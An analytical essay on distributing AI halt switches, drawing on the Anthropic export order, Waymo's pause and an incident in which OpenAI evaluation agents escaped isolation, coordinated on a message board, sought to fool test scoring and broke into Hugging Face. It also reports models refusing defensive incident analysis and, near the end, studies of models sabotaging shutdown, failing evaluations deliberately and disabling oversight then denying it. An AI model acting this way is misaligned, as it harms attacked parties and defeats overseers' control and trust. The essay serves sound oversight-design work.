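Rozenshtein thinks the order had a plausible legal basis, most likely the export regulations. These cover "technology" as well as goods, and treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, immediately and without public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before.

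How well the law fits depends on what the department was controlling. It fits the model's weights most clearly, but these stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on them would not affect ordinary users. It would affect Anthropic's foreign employees, who Rozenshtein points out might include the researchers needed to fix the flaw. The department could also argue that dangerous outputs, such as help with a cyberattack, are controlled technology. A ban on all foreign use is harder to defend, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. To justify one, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous outputs, which was the point in dispute.

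The government's impartiality was also in doubt. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, which was fighting that decision in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new order, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable abilities. It did ask OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). That weakens the charge that it singled out Anthropic, but asking a company to limit a launch is much milder than forcing it to withdraw a model that customers already depend on.

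The Commerce Department had published no limits for AI models, whereas a launch range draws its limits on a map beforehand. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set the standards and the procedure.

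A few days before the export controls ended, the government let Anthropic partly restore access to Mythos 5, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that on 30 June, 18 days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company no longer needed a licence for either model. Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 the next day. In return for the end of the controls, it had agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026). The department that ordered the halt also decided when to end it, and Anthropic had a strong reason to accept its terms whether or not it agreed about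 the danger.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but some of them got online and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI later invited two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They were mainly looking for clues about how to fool the test's automatic scoring. About 95 percent of them ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public.

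The table combines OpenAI's technical report with Hugging Face's statements.

| Date | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | |
| 27 June | An alert leads on-call staff to the test; they advise that it need not stop | |
| 5 to 7 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal service; they rebuild it and resume the tests | |
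| 11 to 13 July | Nobody connects the agents with an outside attack | The attack starts on a Saturday; the company cuts the attackers off on Monday |
| 16 July | | It publishes a warning without knowing the source |
| 17 July | Staff contact Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data are affected | |
| 19 to 20 July | A new alert leads staff to the agents; they stop the tests and tell Hugging Face | It recognises some of the stolen passwords and keys |
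| 21 July | The company names its models publicly | |

The missed halt of 27 June came two weeks before the attack. The on-call staff were awake. According to OpenAI, they had traced the suspicious activity to the test and knew that the agents were using an internal service as a message board and as a route into the network. They still advised against stopping. Alarms about hacking are probably easy to dismiss when the test itself involves hacking.

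OpenAI had a second chance on 5 July, after the agents overloaded the same service and knocked it offline. This time it treated the problem as a security incident, closed the holes it found and resumed the tests two days later. The agents were back on the internet on 8 July. The leaders of the response had not realized how important the message board was, although another team had seen signs of it in May. They repaired the damage but restarted the tests before they understood why the agents had caused it. The Soyuz engineers had made much the same mistake after the coolant fire of December 1966.

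Hugging Face stopped the attack without any control over the agents. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how software that uses AI to sort security alerts detected the intrusion. Staff then closed the flaws that had let the attackers in, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen credentials.

Hugging Face may have lost time over the weekend. Tom's Hardware, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. But Hugging Face said on the Thursday that it had detected the attack "earlier this week". Both could be true if software flagged the attack on Saturday and people responded on Monday. That would also explain why the company's list of improvements includes paging a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

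Hugging Face may also have cut off an attack that was already losing strength. Early on 12 July many of the agents' runs ended at the same moment, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The investigators do not know why. Hugging Face's defences protected only its own systems. Other agents went on working against OpenAI's internal network, and by 19 July they had administrator control of a research cluster.

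To respond to the attack, Hugging Face needed AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The first commercial models it tried refused because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. Tom's Hardware identified these models as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model. For the defenders, the refusals were false halts during an emergency. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours instead of days.

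Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack but said its own security team had also discovered the activity internally. CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, which carries Reuters reporting, cites two people who said OpenAI connected its agent to the breach only after Hugging Face's post of 16 July. It also reports that the companies first made contact around 20 July. An OpenAI spokeswoman complained of "several inaccuracies" but would not specify them.

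OpenAI's later technical report reconciles most of this. The alert on 19 July was about the agents' activity inside OpenAI, and staff linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July, when they found the stolen credentials. OpenAI had already contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a worried customer. On either account, OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible until about a week after the attack had ended. The METR investigators could not check this part, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's own response. The dates are still fairly credible, because they embarrass the company that supplied them.

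After OpenAI identified the agents, it still needed several days to stop everything. It ended the tests on 20 July. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with that family of research models, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down one more version, which staff had found in the meantime. Anthropic had withdrawn two public models within hours. OpenAI probably took longer because researchers can run many versions of an experimental model in different places, whereas customers reach a public model through a service the company controls centrally.

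OpenAI has since changed its rules for halting. When the most severe kind of alert goes off, on-call staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also building a system to end a test automatically if nobody answers. This would provide a loss-of-signal default when the person holding the switch is asleep or away.

The new rule puts the burden on those who want to continue. On 27 June the staff confirmed that the activity was real and let the test run anyway. If the alert had counted as severe, the new rule would have required them to pause. Thirty minutes seems short enough for an attack like this one, since the agents needed almost 13 hours to get from running code on one of Hugging Face's machines to administrator access across several clusters.

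OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is probably optimistic because, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff had used hindsight from the incident to make the monitoring better at spotting this kind of behaviour. The company also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. That is reassuring about deployed models, but it does not help when an on-call team misjudges a real warning.

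When OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, the main research model was still locked away and the company's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. Some other research was slowly resuming under the new controls. OpenAI was also writing clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve a restart.

### California's freeway bar and Waymo's wider pause

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, both develops its driving software and runs the taxi service that uses it. On 11 November 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch of road closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway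 rides nationwide for the second time that year.

Waymo extended the halt beyond the area where the state could require it. If the software misreads road closures in California, it probably misreads them in Arizona too, so stopping only where a regulator had ordered it would have made little sense. This is mild evidence against the fear that a developer will always put revenue first, though Waymo widened the halt only after a regulator had started it.

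Waymo's cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. Waymo could separate freeway trips from city trips, but Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones. How much service each company stopped depended as much on whether it could make these distinctions as on the size of the danger.

According to Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Withdrawing them could cause injuries if passengers switched to ordinary cars. But an average over all roads is a poor guide to the danger of one specific fault. Road workers on foot behind a barrier rely on drivers to stay out, and a car that enters at freeway speed could kill several of them. Barring the cars from freeways mostly meant slower trips for passengers, so it was a sensible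 precaution even though nobody had been hurt.

Waymo can end its own pause in other states when it chooses, but it needs California's agreement to resume there. By 30 November it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

Passengers have a limited halt switch, a button in the app or on a screen in the car that makes the car pull over. Unlike Titov and Strekalov, they have windows, and an attentive passenger might well notice traffic cones and patrol cars before anyone at the company did. But the driving software chooses where to stop, and in this case it had just misjudged the road. Pressing the button is a little like typing "stop" to an AI agent, because it depends on the system that may be at fault. The button also stops only one car, and a passenger has no way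 of knowing whether other cars are making the same mistake.

Waymo's remote staff can see more than one car's problems, but they do not normally steer. They answer requests that the software sends when its confidence is low, and the software determines how to use each answer. This works badly when too many cars need help at once, as happened in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. The cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but some sent a request for confirmation first. The remote staff were at their desks with working connections, but requests arrived faster than they could answer. Cars waited at junctions for answers and held up traffic until Waymo suspended the service.

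## The Soyuz arrangement applied to operator, developer and overseer

If the developer alone held the manual halt switch, as the ground does on the Soyuz, the furniture manufacturer could not stop its own purchasing agent. It could watch the agent and telephone the developer, much as cosmonauts on the pad can report to the bunker. The developer would have to run the agent's program as well as its model, because otherwise the manufacturer could stop the agent by unplugging its own server.

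The Soyuz designers probably relied on fast sensors and well-informed controllers, and an AI developer may have neither. The halt switch could instead go to the operator alone, an external overseer alone, or several parties who can each use it independently.

### The developer alone

The developer knows the model best. Its staff can stop the agent when nobody is at the factory, and they may recognise a fault that affects hundreds of customers before any one customer does. Developers have sometimes halted their own systems quickly. In 2016 Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day after it began producing racist and antisemitic posts, as Perez recounts.

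Tay, however, was embarrassing Microsoft in public, which gave the company a reason to shut it down. An agent that buys too much varnish hurts one customer in private, and a developer that charges by use earns a little more from every mistaken order. The developer also can't see the stockroom to check whether an order is needed.

Competition gives the developer a reason to care about losses that customers can trace to its model, because those customers can leave. Customers can also telephone when they see something wrong, but this helps only if someone answers promptly and tells them what is happening. On modern British trains, a passenger alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver without applying the brakes. In 2013, a motor fault filled a carriage with smoke at Holland Park, on the London Underground. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response and could not open the doors, and about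 thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, according to Perez, but nobody had told the passengers that their message had got through.

Customers may also fear that the developer would use its switch too readily. The Pentagon signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025, but the two later clashed because Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. In a court filing quoted in Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*, the Pentagon argued that Anthropic "could attempt to disable its technology" during a military operation if it thought someone was crossing its red lines. Anthropic denied this, telling a federal appeals court that it cannot see or shut down its models once the Pentagon has deployed them, according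 to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

On 25 September 2026 an appeals court found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The ruling is weak evidence that Anthropic had a secret off-switch. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, suggested forgetting "the concern about the kill switch in real time", because the Pentagon would still worry that the model was unpredictable (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Still, the dispute shows that an operator with vital work may refuse to depend on a switch that only its supplier holds.

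### The operator alone

The manufacturer's staff can see that an order is wrong and can stop their own agent without affecting any other business. The manufacturer also pays for the varnish. Perez notes that banks, hospitals and airlines, too, encounter AI failures before the developer does.

People who are close to a problem do not always act on it. Those who supervise automation tend to trust it even when it is wrong (automation bias), and their attention fades when they rarely have anything to do. Even trained people whose own lives are at risk hold back. Pilots are supposed to abandon an unstable landing approach, but a Flight Safety Foundation study cited by Perez found that they did so only about 3 percent of the time.

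The operator may also take the blame for a system it barely controls. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares a person in this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person nearest to an automated system instead protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame.

One of her main examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, which had started automatically. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters and the designers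 had not provided the reading the operators needed.

Three Mile Island partly supports the Soyuz designers, because the automatic equipment responded correctly and the operators were wrong to override it. But the operators caused the damage by switching off a protection, whereas a halt switch would let the manufacturer stop its agent but not prevent anyone else from halting it. Taking that switch away would also make Elish's problem worse, because the manufacturer would still owe its suppliers for varnish it had no power to refuse.

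The better argument against relying on the operator alone is that it cannot see some faults. Perez points out that airlines employ their own engineers and monitor flight data, so they can challenge an aircraft maker with some independence. The manufacturer using the AI agent cannot inspect the model. It will notice a row of lorries full of varnish, but it may never notice that the agent is paying every supplier 2 percent too much.

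### The overseer alone

An external overseer does not earn fees from the model or depend on it for supplies. Aviation shows how well external oversight can work. The American regulator grounded the Boeing 787 after two battery incidents in January 2013. The order set no date for a return to service, as with the later grounding of the 737 MAX. Airlines could resume flights only once there was proof that the battery system had been modified.

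Aviation regulators can draw on compulsory incident reports and independent investigators, but AI overseers depend mostly on what companies tell them, which may come late. Under the AI Act, a developer has up to 15 days to report a serious incident involving a high-risk system, or ten if someone has died. The purchasing agent could order enough stock to fill a warehouse in that time, and the deadline may not cover it at all, because it probably isn't a high-risk system.

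An overseer that knows little about individual systems may also halt too many of them. After the US government banned deep-water drilling in 2010, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Perez cites an estimate of about 60,000 lost jobs along the coast. These effects continued after the ban ended.

Governments can also use a halt against a company they dislike. The June 2026 order against Anthropic came from the same administration as the Pentagon's supply-chain label, which Rozenshtein considered legally dubious. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the appeals court upheld that label 2–1, while a judge in San Francisco had found a separate designation unlawful in August. Both rulings came months after the dispute began, too late for a company whose customers need a model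 back within days.

Lawmakers could reduce the risk of misuse by publishing the grounds for a halt in advance and making every halt order expire. Those limits would not make the overseer faster or better informed. An overseer's switch is therefore most useful against widespread harms that build up slowly, and against harms to people whom neither the operator nor the developer has much reason to protect.

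### Several holders who can each act alone

Under an any-one rule, an absent party cannot block a halt, and each holder can act on the dangers it sees best. The manufacturer can stop a strange order, the developer a fault that affects many customers, and the overseer a product that harms the public.

The drawback is more false halts, and how much they matter depends on the disruption each one causes. Greater Anglia, a British train company, counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused just over 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. The law punishes misuse with a fine, but trains still carry the alarms. A mistaken halt of one purchasing agent is about as minor, but the developer should need much stronger evidence before halting the model behind thousands of agents, because a mistake would disrupt them all.

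The holders do not need equal powers. California changed its refinery rules after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond plant. Any refinery employee may now recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of a unit may order one. A button that let any factory employee pause new orders would go further than the California rules, because every employee could act instead of only recommending action.

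Sharing the power to halt also means that each party may leave the job to the others. The manufacturer could assume that the developer monitors the agent at weekends, while the developer assumes that the manufacturer does. Their contract should therefore state who watches for which danger and at what hours. With those duties assigned, letting any one party halt the purchasing agent works better than giving the switch to a single holder, as long as each party's switch covers only what that party can judge.

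### Perez's proposals

Perez also rejects a single kill switch, because different firms control the program, the model and the computers they run on. He would require each firm to maintain a way of stopping its own part and to use it when ordered. A common plan would have to bind everyone needed for a halt before the system went into service. He does not trust voluntary cooperation. After the Conficker computer worm began spreading in November 2008, antivirus companies, internet registries and others worked together to contain it. One participant recalled that the group could not force anyone to do anything, because they would have quit.

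When harm is serious and imminent, Perez would let the responsible agency give emergency orders to the companies that supply computing power, host models or carry an agent's requests to its tools. The agency would have to name the activity to stop, give reasons and limit the disruption to other users. It would also have to set the conditions for resuming and name who could certify that the company had met them. Each order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed a fresh need, and affected companies could ask for a prompt review.

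These limits would address many objections to the June order against Anthropic. They would do little for the furniture manufacturer, because surplus varnish poses no imminent danger and no agency supervises purchasing agents. For ordinary commercial losses, the firms involved would still have to halt the system themselves.

Perez also wants operators' evidence to carry more weight. Operators would be able to see how the developer had tested the system. They would report serious incidents to the regulator and the developer at the same time, whereas the AI Act requires them to inform the developer first. If an operator supplied credible evidence of danger, the regulator would have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision by a deadline.

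Outside evaluators would gain an enforceable right to inspect models and contest the developer's findings. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed something similar in September 2026. Under his proposal, independent evaluators would work inside AI companies with the same access as employees and a right to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this, but no law requires it. Connecticut plans a trial from 2027 to 2030 in which up to five approved organisations will assess AI models, though developers can decline.

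The remaining proposals assume that some halts will fail. Equipment under an agent's control would have a clearly marked manual stop that anyone present could use without a password. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to provide a minimum service while an AI system was off. Institutions would keep offline copies of essential records where no agent could alter them. Some actions would take effect only after a delay, during which a person could cancel them.

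This delay is the most useful of Perez's ideas for the manufacturer, but it has to last longer than the staff's absence. If an order is placed on Friday evening and everyone returns on Monday, it should be held until Monday morning so that someone has time to cancel it, since an hour's hold would achieve nothing. Perez would delay only actions whose potential harm justifies it, so the manufacturer could hold unusually large orders and let routine ones for glue go through.

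### When the operator or the developer cannot act

Suppose at 6 p.m. on a Friday the agent starts ordering varnish by the drum instead of the litre, in batches small enough to stay under its spending limit. The table shows what would probably happen if one party could not act. "Overseer alone" means the agent stops only on the overseer's order, which either company can carry out.

| Who cannot act | Developer alone | Operator alone | Overseer alone | Any of the three |
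|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, asleep | A halt only if the developer notices | No halt until Monday | Probably no halt, since nobody has reported anything | Much the same as developer alone |
| Operator, locked out | Staff telephone and the developer halts the agent | No halt until staff regain access | A halt after days, if staff report the problem | Staff telephone and the developer halts the agent |
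| Operator, insolvent | A halt if the developer notices or its fees go unpaid | No halt until someone takes over and finds the agent | A court can order a halt | A halt by whichever remaining party acts first |
| Developer, locked out, blind or cut off | No halt | The operator halts the agent | A slow halt, through an order to the operator | The operator halts the agent |

If the staff are asleep, taking away their halt switch does no additional harm, because they weren't going to use it. But the developer can't see the stockroom, so it will probably miss the problem too.

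Locked-out staff can see the danger but cannot stop it. The developer's switch is valuable here, provided that someone at the developer answers the telephone and can verify who is calling. Under the Soyuz arrangement, the manufacturer's staff would never be able to stop the system themselves, even when their accounts were working normally.

In an insolvency, harm builds up more slowly, over days or weeks. As staff leave, the agent may go on ordering goods that the company cannot pay for, and the suppliers bear the loss. An administrator appointed to run the company inherits its authority but may not know that the agent exists. The developer might cut off the account over unpaid fees, but this would protect the suppliers only by accident. A court is better placed to step in than usual, because it has more time and may already be supervising the company's affairs.

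Whoever steps in for an absent operator also needs to know how to stop the system safely. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, in Quebec. He applied too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. That night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Stopping the purchasing agent on a Friday night would be less dangerous, but the developer would also need to know which payments had to continue.

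If the developer's whole service goes down, the agent stops receiving decisions, and somebody at the factory has to sort out half-finished purchases. The outcome is worse if the model keeps running while an attack locks the developer's staff out of their controls, or if the customer has installed the model where the developer cannot see or reach it, as Anthropic says is the case with the Pentagon. In either case, a rule that only the developer may halt the system would leave nobody able to do so.

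The value of giving the operator a switch as well can be written as a product:

extra emergencies halted = P(the others miss it) × P(the operator acts, given that they do)

An operator who is asleep can't act in the emergencies that the developer and overseer miss, so the operator's switch adds nothing. Suppose instead that the operator would act in 70 percent of them. If the developer and overseer together catch 95 percent of emergencies, the operator catches another 3.5 in every 100. If they see almost nothing and catch only 10 percent, the operator catches another 63. These figures are invented, but they show why excluding the crew does the least harm when the ground has a good view, as Soyuz controllers did in 1983. A developer has a poor view of one customer's varnish orders, so excluding the operator there would do much more harm.

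### Preparing for an absent holder

An automatic trigger is the best protection when everyone is asleep. If the manufacturer's program had refused to order more varnish in a week than the factory normally uses in a month, it would have stopped the drum orders on Friday night. Such a rule catches only the mistakes that somebody has foreseen. It also has to be kept where neither the agent nor an intruder can change it. In 2017 investigators found the Triton malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. Its makers had designed it to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state.

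Naming a successor takes little effort and helps with illness, holidays and insolvency. Before any emergency, the successor needs a login, clear authority and a note of what must keep running. The login won't work if the whole login system has failed, so the manufacturer also needs a second channel that does not depend on that system. For example, its bank could agree to freeze the agent's payments after a telephone call from either of two directors.

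A loss-of-signal default covers unplanned absences. Railways used one before they had radio. Under the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, the guard of a stalled train walked back along the line and fixed small explosive charges to the rail. A driver who set one off had to stop, and if he received no other signal, he had to assume there was danger.

The manufacturer could likewise have the agent stop placing new orders if no authorised person had checked it for 24 hours. But if someone last checked it at five on Friday, the mistaken ordering would continue for 23 hours before the pause. This rule would also stop the agent every weekend, which the manufacturer could tolerate when ordering varnish but a hospital could not when ordering medicines.

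A named successor and a second channel help only if people can recognise an emergency. In 2014 a toxic gas release killed four workers at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas. Alarms had warned of high pressure, but the staff attributed it to a familiar condensation problem, so they could not act usefully even though they were awake and at their posts.

Practice probably helps. After the escalator death near Boston, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the stop buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, someone pressed the button within about two minutes. In the first accident, the escalator had run for more than twenty minutes without being stopped. Two accidents can't prove much, and news of the death may have taught people as much as the campaign did. Even so, the manufacturer could hold an occasional drill in which an employee phones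 the developer on a Friday evening and asks it to stop a test agent, to find out whether anyone answers.

If the manufacturer could adopt only one of these measures, it should choose the limit on quantities. Like the limit, the loss-of-signal default works before anyone notices the problem, but it would have let the mistaken orders continue for most of a day. The second channel should come next, because a bank that can freeze payments helps if the staff are locked out or the developer has failed.

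### Where the analogy fails

Unlike a Soyuz crew, an AI operator can often escape the consequences of a missed abort. If the manufacturer's hiring system wrongly rejects older applicants, the applicants bear the loss and the manufacturer may never find out. So the argument that the operator should hold the switch because it bears the loss applies to the purchasing agent but not to the hiring system. The applicants are more like the people under a rocket's flight path, whom the range safety officer protects.

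The two technologies also differ in scale. An escape rocket serves one crew on one flight, so a false abort ruins one mission. A popular model may serve hundreds of millions of people, and a false halt could interrupt all of them. A missed halt is also worse, because the same fault can appear in every deployment at once. The developer therefore has a reason to build switches that halt the model for a single customer or a single kind of use.

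In 1964, Soyuz engineers could agree on a list of likely failures and build sensors to detect them. An AI agent can go wrong without any single event that a sensor could detect. It may drift from its task through small steps that each look reasonable. In a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori, which Perez cites, a simple monitor detected about 95 percent of violations, on average almost four steps before they happened. This is encouraging, but a laboratory test covers only the violations its designers thought of, and a new kind of agent may fail in a new way.

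The most important difference is that a rocket does not react to people trying to stop it, while an AI model can. Perez describes experiments in which Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish a task, even after explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. Most models resisted more often when the instruction was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and is supposed to outrank anything a user types.

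The conditions in such tests are artificial. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless tasks, models showed a tendency to resist shutdown about 16 percent of the time, and Perez found only two cases of resistance among his 1,213 incidents. But most of the 1,213 involved systems that could not act on their own, so they provide little evidence about what capable agents will do.

This possibility weakens two of the safeguards that work for rockets. A drill can show whether people answer the telephone, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently in a real emergency. In experiments, models have also deliberately failed evaluations, and have disabled oversight mechanisms and then denied it, so an agent's own account of its work is poor evidence for deciding whether to stop it. The manufacturer should have someone count the drums in the warehouse and compare the total with the bank's payment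 records, because the agent can't alter either.
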